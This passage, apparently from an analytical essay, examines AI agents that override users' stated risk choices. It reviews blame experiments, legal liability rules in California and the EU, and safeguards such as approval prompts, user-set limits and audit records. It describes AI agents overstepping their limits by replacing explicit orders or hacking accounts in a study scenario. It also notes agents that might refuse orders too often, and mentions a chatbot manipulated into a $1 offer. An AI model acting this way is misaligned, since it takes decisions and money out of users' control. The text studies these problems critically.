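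The conflict is therefore smaller than it seems. Results affect judgements in both settings, and the apparent difference in strength may come mostly from what the researchers asked and how closely the result followed from the choice. None of these experiments varied both, so we can't say how much each contributes. Because judgements may depend on the question asked, a client's satisfaction after a lucky override may not show how wrong she thinks the override was.

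The nursing experiment also tests only half of the claim about asymmetric blame. In the better of its two outcomes, the patient's condition doesn't change. Nobody learns that the medicine saved his life, so the experiment can't show whether success would excuse the nurse who forced him to take it.

### An AI that chooses its own means

Two experiments from 2026 examined how people divide responsibility between a user and an AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asks an AI to make money, which the AI does by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the blame each deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. The average gap between a participant's two ratings was about two thirds of the standard deviation of those gaps.

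Carro and Lagnado then varied who chose the goal and who chose the hacking, first with about 160 people and then with about 160 others, who read stories with the roles reversed.

| What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
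| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

An AI that chose illegal means got much more blame than one that followed an order to use them. This supports part of the case for holding whoever overrides a choice responsible, since people blame whoever made the harmful choice. But humans got more blame than AI systems for comparable behaviour. A human who chose hacking scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI.

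That seems to conflict with the harsher judgements of robot nurses. This may be because the nursing experiments measured approval of the behaviour, while Carro and Lagnado asked about blame. People also don't always blame machines less than humans, and the setting probably matters too. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier studies in which people blamed automated driving systems more than humans, and another in which people blamed a farming robot less than a human or a company that had made the same decision.

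The user's score is harder to reconcile with full ownership, which assigns her no blame. Participants gave her about 50 points of blame for asking the AI to make money, and nearly as many when the AI also chose the goal. They rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the AI more without blaming her less.

However, when another 160 people read a version that described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although she had done the same thing. In another experiment, adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered participants' blame ratings for the user, but had little effect on those for the AI. How much people blame a user evidently depends on who else is in the story, so a survey that leaves out the firm may lead people to blame users more than they otherwise would.

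The user in these stories did not specify the means, so the AI abused its discretion rather than overriding an explicit choice. The hacking was also illegal and harmed other people. Participants might have found it much less wrong if the AI had bought a risky share with the user's own money. Every story ended in financial losses, so the study does not show whether a good result would have reduced the AI's blame.

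### An AI that leaves only one option

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked the people in control how responsible they felt. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that encountered ten critical situations, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI system left some participants all six possible actions and greyed out all but four, two or one for the others. Participants could also reject every action. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one bad result before answering questions about responsibility.

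Participants with only one available action felt much less responsible than those with two or six, and the latter two groups didn't differ significantly. The number of options explains about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranks of participants' ratings of their own responsibility, but only about 4 per cent for their ratings of the AI's responsibility, based on a standard conversion of the reported test statistics. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups.

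So participants who felt less responsible didn't simply assign that responsibility to someone else. A firm can't assume that users who feel less responsible for an override will hold the firm more responsible, and users can't assume that other people will see it that way either.

The result gives some support to the view that a user bears little responsibility when an agent replaces her choice. After a substitution, she has no more say over the outcome than someone with a single button to press. But these participants could see that the AI had removed their options, and they could refuse the one that remained. A user whose agent secretly buys a different investment may feel no responsibility, or may wrongly blame herself for a decision she thinks she made.

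Faas and colleagues measured how people felt about their own part, which may differ from how much blame an observer would give them. They also compared levels of restriction, not requests for more or less risk. Their AI left the correct action available in all but the last situation, so it generally restricted people without leading them to a wrong action.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to directly test how people judge an AI for overriding a stated risk preference. Existing studies each address parts of this question.

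| Experiment | Who made the choice | Stated wish about risk | Results that people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurdal and colleagues | Human | None | Lottery wins or loses |
| König-Kersting and colleagues | Human | Level of investment | Investment succeeds or fails |
| Awad and Levine | Human or machine | None | Death |
| Laakasuo and colleagues | Human or robot | Refusal of medicine | Death or no change |
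| Carro and Lagnado | Human or AI | None | Financial loss |
| Faas and colleagues | Human, with options limited by an AI | None | Crash in the last situation |

A direct test could use a two-by-two design in which the AI always overrides the user. Researchers would vary whether the override is cautious or bold and whether the share succeeds or fails. They would also need to change the payoffs in the €10,000 case, because an unlucky cautious override there costs the user more than an unlucky bold one. If the safe option paid €11,000 and the share still paid €14,000 or €8,000, every override would leave her €3,000 better or worse off than her own choice would have.

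| Override | Share pays €14,000 | Share pays €8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold: user asked for the safe option | +€3,000 | −€3,000 |
| Cautious: user asked for the share | −€3,000 | +€3,000 |

The two options would also have the same average payoff, so the AI could not justify either override as a way to raise the user's expected earnings. Participants should see her exact request and the odds, and learn that the AI understood both and acted for her good. Otherwise, some may think that it misread her or was trying to earn a commission.

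These four groups could show whether people judge cautious and bold overrides differently after the same gain or loss. To test whether blame is asymmetric, researchers would need two more groups, one for each kind of override, who judge the AI before anyone knows what the share will pay. If people accept the asymmetry, they should blame the AI more after a loss than when the result is unknown, but no less after a gain. If they judge by results, they should also blame it less after a gain. If they set luck aside, the result should make no difference.

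Groups in which the AI follows the request would show how much blame comes from the override itself. Researchers could also use them to compare a loss that the user asked to risk with an equal loss that she didn't, a comparison missing from the investment experiment.

The questions should ask separately about blame for the AI, the firm and the user, and also about compensation and satisfaction. A participant could then say that the firm did wrong even though she is pleased with the money and thinks it owes her nothing, which a single rating could not record. Some participants should judge an AI that has invested a smaller sum of their own money, because people reading about a stranger may care less about the result.

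Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the result affects blame for bold overrides by 0.55 standard deviations and blame for cautious overrides by half as much. The larger effect is about the size of the effect that the patient's death had on approval of the nurses. Researchers would need roughly 400 people in each of the four main groups, or about 1,700 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. A study with 50 or 100 people in each group could easily miss it and lead researchers to conclude wrongly that people treat the two overrides alike.

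Finally, researchers could show participants the opposite result and let them change their first answer. People who have seen only one result can't compare it with what else might have happened. Someone who blames an AI heavily for losing €3,000 may revise her answer when she learns that another user's AI did the same thing and gained €3,000. If she keeps her answer and blames the lucky AI less, she probably thinks that results should affect blame.

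## Deciding in advance when an AI may override and who answers for it

In one experiment on blame, participants blamed the user less when the story mentioned a careless developer. The blame people assign after a loss can therefore depend on who comes to mind. Firms, regulators and users can avoid some of this problem by deciding when an agent may override a user's choice, and who answers for it, before anyone uses the agent.

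### Can an override be nobody's fault?

If an AI agent can't be blamed, the blame has to fall on the people around it, but some philosophers doubt that it always can. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument for this doubt. Only the developers, the user or the machine could be responsible for what an autonomous machine does. The developers often aren't responsible, because they don't control its actions. The user doesn't control them either, and it makes no sense to hold the machine morally responsible. So a machine can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

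A gap can also be partial. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer define a gap as any case in which the people involved are less accountable than seems fitting. If three engineers each make a slight mistake and a user loses her pension, their combined fault may seem too small for the harm.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm replies that an AI system usually acts in partnership with people, so what we say the AI did is often something they did together. In his example, an adult and a child rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary. The adult bears most or all of the responsibility.

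Nyholm applies this to two car crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla driving itself hit a truck. If the driver had been told to watch the road and was ready to take over, he could be accountable for the crash. In the other, a Google car hit a bus. If the person inside could not supervise the car, while Google monitored it and updated it to drive as Google thought best, then Google was the supervisor and at least partly responsible. Google accepted some responsibility.

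A developer can be responsible for an override without having foreseen it, because its engineers can test whether the agent replaces users' orders and its managers decide whether to release an agent that does. Sparrow could object that supervising a machine isn't the same as controlling it, since nobody at Google chose to hit a bus, but the developer does control testing and release. The user is usually more like the passenger in Google's car, because she learns of the override, if at all, after it happens.

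Nyholm's reply doesn't close every gap in blame. Suppose thorough tests find no overrides in a million orders, and the agent then replaces an order after a combination of messages that nobody could have expected. Perhaps nobody is to blame. The user has still lost money, but a firm can owe her compensation even if it did nothing wrong.

### Who set the agent's attitude to risk?

An override may involve up to three parties. A developer builds the agent, a business such as a bank may offer it to customers, and the user gives it orders. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven designs, ranked from least to most developer control over the agent's risk attitude. The table's last column suggests who should normally answer for it if an agent of each design overrides a user's clear request.

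| Design | Where the risk attitude comes from | Who should answer for an override |
|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | The agent copies the user's | The developer, unless the business changed the agent |
| Deference with guardrails | The agent copies the user's, within limits | Whoever set the limit and let the agent enforce it by substitution |
| Partly adjustable default | The agent starts from a default and moves some way towards the user's | Whoever chose the default |
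| Demographic | The agent uses the attitude common in the user's group | Whoever decided to judge her by her group |
| Menu | The user picks one of several fixed profiles | The developer, if the agent departs from the profile |
| Fixed by domain | The developer sets one attitude for each kind of task | The developer |
| Fixed for everything | The developer sets a single attitude | The developer, and the business if it gave the agent an unsuitable job |

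The adjustable default can cause an override that nobody intended. Suppose an agent starts at r(p) = p and its user has r(p) = p². If the agent has moved only a quarter of the way, to r(p) = p^1.25, it values the share in the €10,000 case at about €10,520, so it would buy the share even though she asked for the safe option. The developer chose both the starting point and how far the agent lets it outweigh a clear request.

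If an AI overrides choices based on a user's demographic group, the user has another reason to complain. A 70-year-old who asks for the share but gets the safe option because most people her age are cautious can object that the AI used strangers' preferences to decide what to do with her money.

A user who picks a risk profile from a menu answers for its ordinary results, but the developer keeps some responsibility. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect that developers might face less legal liability if agents came to match their users very accurately. The developers would still be morally responsible for building tools that help people take harmful risks.

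#### The limits of acting for someone

In *Avatars as Proxies*, Sweeney (2023) gives an example that helps separate the user's responsibility from the agent's. Bill asks John to cast his vote at a council meeting. John casts it and also starts a fight. Bill is responsible for the vote but not the fight, because their arrangement covered only voting.

Responsibility for an override is harder to assign, because the agent is acting on a matter the user delegated to it. Suppose John casts Bill's vote against a motion that Bill told him to support. The council may have to count the vote as Bill's, but Bill can still blame John. Similarly, a user may be bound by a purchase her agent made from a seller, yet have good grounds for complaint against the people who built or supplied the agent.

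Sweeney warns that the limits of such arrangements are usually unspoken and that a proxy often has to guess what the person would want. People represented by AI could therefore have to answer for things they would never have done. Writing the limits down beforehand makes this less likely.

#### When a business offers the agent

A business can be held responsible for what its AI system tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline's policy didn't allow, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It is much harder to hold a business responsible when the customer tricked the system. A customer manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering him a new car for $1, and the dealership didn't have to honour the offer.

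Suppose a bank offers its customers an agent, and the agent puts the user's €10,000 into a deposit instead of the share she asked for. If the bank instructed the agent to do this to protect customers from the risk of single shares, the bank is mainly to blame. The developer shares the blame if it let businesses give such instructions without telling users.

If the bank gave no such instruction, but the developer's tests had shown that the agent replaces one share order in 200, the developer is mainly to blame for releasing it without a warning. If the developer did warn the bank and the bank went ahead anyway, the bank is to blame as well.

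### Two laws on who pays

#### California rules out one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (listed as AB 316 in California Courts, 2025) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

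The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), describes the bill as largely preemptive because nobody had yet tested the autonomy defence in court. In its example, a software firm skips safety tests on a navigation system, and a car accelerates at an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian must still prove that the firm owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The firm can still argue that the carmaker should have given the driver a way to take over.

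TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, and remove arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text expressly keeps those arguments, which resolves much of this objection. TechNet also complained that the bill doesn't specify how a court should divide fault among several parties. This objection is stronger, because the ban applies equally to those who develop AI and those who use it.

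In the €10,000 case, a bank in California couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent chose the deposit on its own. It could still argue that the user gave the agent false information. If a court put 20 per cent of the fault for a €2,300 loss on her, she would recover €1,840 under the state's comparative negligence rule. She would also need a valid legal claim, because section 1714.46 removes a defence without creating a new right to sue.

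#### The EU directive leaves out money lost on investments

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that the directive covers software, including cloud services, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

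The directive covers only personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the claimant didn't use exclusively for work. A fall in a share price is none of these, so a user whose agent loses €2,300 in an unwanted investment appears to have no claim under the directive, however clear the override was.

She might have a claim if the agent had swapped her food order and made her ill. She would still have to show a defect, which generally means the product isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. An agent that overrides users about food or medicine is easier to call unsafe than one that buys the wrong share.

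Where the directive does apply, it makes it harder for a developer to disclaim responsibility for its agent. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a product should count as within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. The Legal 500 says that a manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if an update caused it. So a developer that introduces a defect by changing its agent's override policy after the sale can't use the timing to avoid liability for the resulting injuries.

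Users in the EU have to look outside the product rules to recover financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. National law, such as the German rules on acting against someone's instructions, still largely governs liability outside the product rules.

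EU countries also had until 9 December 2026 to put the product rules into their own law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had adopted its legislation by June 2026, and Matheson reported in early December that Ireland hadn't yet published a draft. In October 2026, the UK's Law Commission opened a consultation on bringing software and AI under British product liability rules.

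### What one-sided blame does to incentives

Suppose a user tells her agent to pay €50,000 to a new supplier for goods she can resell at a €5,000 profit. The supplier has a 20 per cent chance of being a fraud, in which case she loses the €50,000. The agent could instead buy the same goods from an established supplier, at a price that leaves her no profit. This cautious override saves her €50,000 in 20 per cent of cases and costs her €5,000 in the other 80 per cent. Averaged over all cases, it saves her €10,000 and costs her €4,000.

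The table shows how an agent would act if its developer trained it only to minimize the blame, counting each euro of loss as one unit.

| What the agent's side answers for | Average blame for overriding | Average blame for complying | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only losses from overriding | 4,000 | 0 | Never overrides |
| Only losses it could have prevented | 0 | 10,000 | Always overrides |
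| Both, equally | 4,000 | 10,000 | Overrides |
| Both, with override losses counting three times | 12,000 | 10,000 | Complies |

The agent complies instead of overriding if losses from overriding count more than 10,000 / 4,000 = 2.5 times as much as losses it could have prevented. A weight between 1 and 2.5 holds overrides to a stricter standard, but the agent will still override in this case.

#### An agent with an alarm

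Most agents would have some evidence about which suppliers are frauds. Clatterbuck and colleagues use two tuberculosis tests to explain how to choose between imperfect warnings. One test misses ten in a hundred sick patients and wrongly flags one in a hundred healthy patients. The other misses one in a hundred sick patients and wrongly flags ten in a hundred healthy ones. The better choice depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose the agent can use either of two fraud alarms with the same error rates as these tests, and overrides the user only when the alarm sounds.

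| Alarm | Frauds missed | Honest suppliers rejected | Average saving | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10% | 1% | €9,000 | €40 |
| Sensitive | 1% | 10% | €9,900 | €400 |

If both kinds of loss count equally, the sensitive alarm is better, with a net benefit of €9,500 against €8,960 for the quiet one. If override losses count more than 2.5 times as much, the quiet alarm is better. Stricter blame for overrides can therefore lead the developer to choose an alarm that interferes with fewer honest deals, without making a well-informed agent passive. But if the agent's side is responsible only for override losses, it has no reason to act, even with an excellent alarm.

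#### Blame for failing to warn

The calculation so far assumes, usually wrongly, that the agent has only two choices and that its side deserves blame when a deal the user asked for goes wrong. The agent can also tell the user about the 20 per cent chance of fraud, and if she still wants the deal, she is responsible for any loss. Blaming the agent for complying would push it to override people who have made an informed choice.

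The agent's side should answer for failing to warn the user. If a warning costs €5 of her time, and the agent's side would answer for an average loss of €10,000 if the agent stayed silent or €4,000 if it overrode her choice, warning her is the cheapest course. Strict blame for overrides does little harm in a case like this, because the agent still has a good reason to warn her.

Her request is a good reason to check what she knows. If she values every euro equally, she would accept the deal only if r(0.8) were above 50,000 / 55,000, or about 0.91. Even a bold user with r(p) = p^0.5 would turn it down, because she would value it at about €810 less than the alternative. She may be bolder still, or badly need the €5,000 profit, but she may also not know that one in five such suppliers is a fraud.

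Blaming developers when an agent overrides the user, but not when it does nothing, does harm in real emergencies when the agent can't reach the user. Excusing permissible overrides removes the fear of blame for them, but it gives developers no reason to build an agent that can handle emergencies, since they still aren't blamed if it does nothing. A firm that advertises protection in emergencies should therefore be held responsible for failing to provide it.

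#### Putting a price on autonomy

An override also takes away the user's say in the matter. If we value that loss at €A each time, the override in the supplier case is worthwhile only if 10,000 is greater than 4,000 + A, so A must be below €6,000. More generally, the chance of fraud has to exceed (5,000 + A) / 55,000, which is about 9 per cent if A is zero and 50 per cent if A is €22,500.

The developer is a poor choice to set this figure alone, because it may gain from setting the figure low. If the established supplier pays the developer a commission, the developer earns money from every override. A regulator has less to gain, but it would have to use the same figure for people to whom the choice means very different things.

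The user knows best how much the choice matters to her. But if she tells the agent to switch suppliers whenever that saves her at least €6,000 on average, she has agreed to the switch, so it is no longer an override. Someone else needs to set a price only for users who haven't given such permission.

Many people care most about making their own decisions when the stakes are high, and a fixed sum protects them poorly. A sum of €7,000 would stop the override in the supplier case. If every amount in the case were ten times larger, the override would save €100,000 and cost €40,000, and €7,000 would no longer stop it. A regulator would do better to forbid overrides outside emergencies by default and let each user relax that rule for herself.

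### Safeguards and how they fail

#### Asking first

The simplest safeguard is to ask the user before departing from her request, but this often fails because she approves without thinking. If an agent asks about each of 50 orders a week and only one order a year needs a second look, she will soon stop reading the questions. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with privacy notices. People can't weigh the benefits and drawbacks across all the organisations they deal with, and the design of many notices steers them towards agreeing.

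A request for approval can also shift blame to someone who has no real control. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while test driver Rafaela Vasquez was supervising it. As Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, the car's system detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying it, and sounded an alert with only 0.2 seconds left. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that Vasquez believed was working.

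American safety investigators named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety culture. Vasquez says she was looking at a work phone that Uber had told her to monitor. Prosecutors charged only her, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser crime. A whistleblower described Uber as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

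An agent that gives a user five seconds to approve a change to her investments puts her in a similar position. Agents should therefore ask questions rarely, give users enough time to answer, and not treat silence as consent.

#### Limits the user sets in advance

A user can decide beforehand what the agent may do without asking. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 Americans, who often wanted AI to do much of a task while people kept oversight or the final decision. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional matters. The survey didn't cover overrides, but it suggests that many users would want different limits for different parts of their lives.

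There is also a theoretical case for setting limits by area. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that letting an agent make every possible decision for you is rational only if its values match yours almost perfectly. Letting it make particular kinds of decision can be rational with a much looser match.

In one example, a woman will get the chance to buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is one half. Her AI agent's estimate will be either 60 or 40 per cent. She thinks the agent is so underconfident that an estimate of 60 per cent would convince her it will rain, and 40 per cent would convince her it won't.

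At a price of 50 cents, the agent buys the bet only when its estimate is 60 per cent, so she expects to gain. At 90 cents it never buys, although she would want it to when its estimate is 60 per cent. But she wouldn't have bought at 90 cents on her own either, so she loses nothing by delegating. She can sensibly leave this bet to the agent at any price, even though she would disagree with some of its decisions.

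The proof assumes that both the user and the agent maximise expected utility, so it doesn't directly cover users with the risk attitudes that Buchak describes. It also concerns decisions that a user chooses to hand over. It supports letting her say "you may switch to a cheaper flight, but don't touch my savings", but it doesn't support letting the agent judge for itself where it is more competent than she is.

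A user's limits can get lost when one agent hands work to another. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, a user's agent asks a travel agent's system to arrange a trip, and that system passes the hotel booking to a third agent. If the user had insisted on refundable bookings, the third agent might never receive that instruction. Some systems let users restrict what their agents may do and pass those restrictions on to later agents.

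The agents further down must also respect the limit on risk. Kochar and colleagues report that Do Not Track, a browser signal that let people ask websites not to track them, failed because it relied on the websites' goodwill. Laws in several American states back a later signal, Global Privacy Control, and compliance is slowly improving. A limit on risk would probably need similar backing for agents from different firms to follow it.

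#### Refusing openly

When an agent openly refuses an order, the user can still carry it out another way if one exists and she has enough time. An agent that refuses to pay the supplier five minutes before the offer expires has in effect made the decision for her. To avoid this, a developer can publish the kinds of order its agent won't carry out, so that users know before they depend on it.

The safeguard also weakens if a few firms supply most agents. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a handful of companies could make decisions that millions of people used to make for themselves. If every widely used agent refused to buy single shares, most users would lose that option even though no agent had overridden a choice. A firm might also make its agent refuse too often, because refusals, like cautious overrides, rarely produce a visible loss.

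#### Telling the user and letting her reverse the change

An agent that overrides a user in an emergency should tell her what she asked for, what it did instead and how long she has to reverse it. This notice is of little use when reversal is allowed but impractical. If the established supplier charges €3,000 to cancel, the user has to pay more than half of her expected profit to get back to the deal she wanted, and the new supplier may have sold the goods to someone else.

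The agent can reduce the problem by choosing a substitute that is easy to undo. In the supplier case, it might reserve the goods with the established supplier for a day before buying them.

#### Keeping a record of the decision

A record can show who was responsible for an override, though it doesn't prevent one. It should include the user's exact words, how the agent understood them, the odds it estimated, the options it considered, and who set the rules in force.

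When agents delegate work to other agents, the record must also show which one acted and for whom. Kochar and colleagues warn that without this information nobody may be able to assign responsibility. A firm that keeps the only copy of the record can withhold it. The EU directive discourages this, at least for the losses it covers, because courts can order a firm to disclose evidence and may presume that its product was defective if it fails to comply.

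Records from many users can show how an agent's policy works in practice. American rules on workplace pensions offer a model. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how these rules require plan operators to show savers each fund's returns over one, five and ten years alongside a market index's. A developer could likewise publish how many requests its agent replaced, how many users reversed the change, and how the results compared with what users had requested.

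It would need to report both kinds of error. In a thousand overrides like the one in the supplier case, about 200 users would avoid losing €50,000 each and about 800 would each miss a €5,000 profit. A firm could truthfully advertise that its agent had saved customers €10 million without mentioning the €4 million in profit they had missed.
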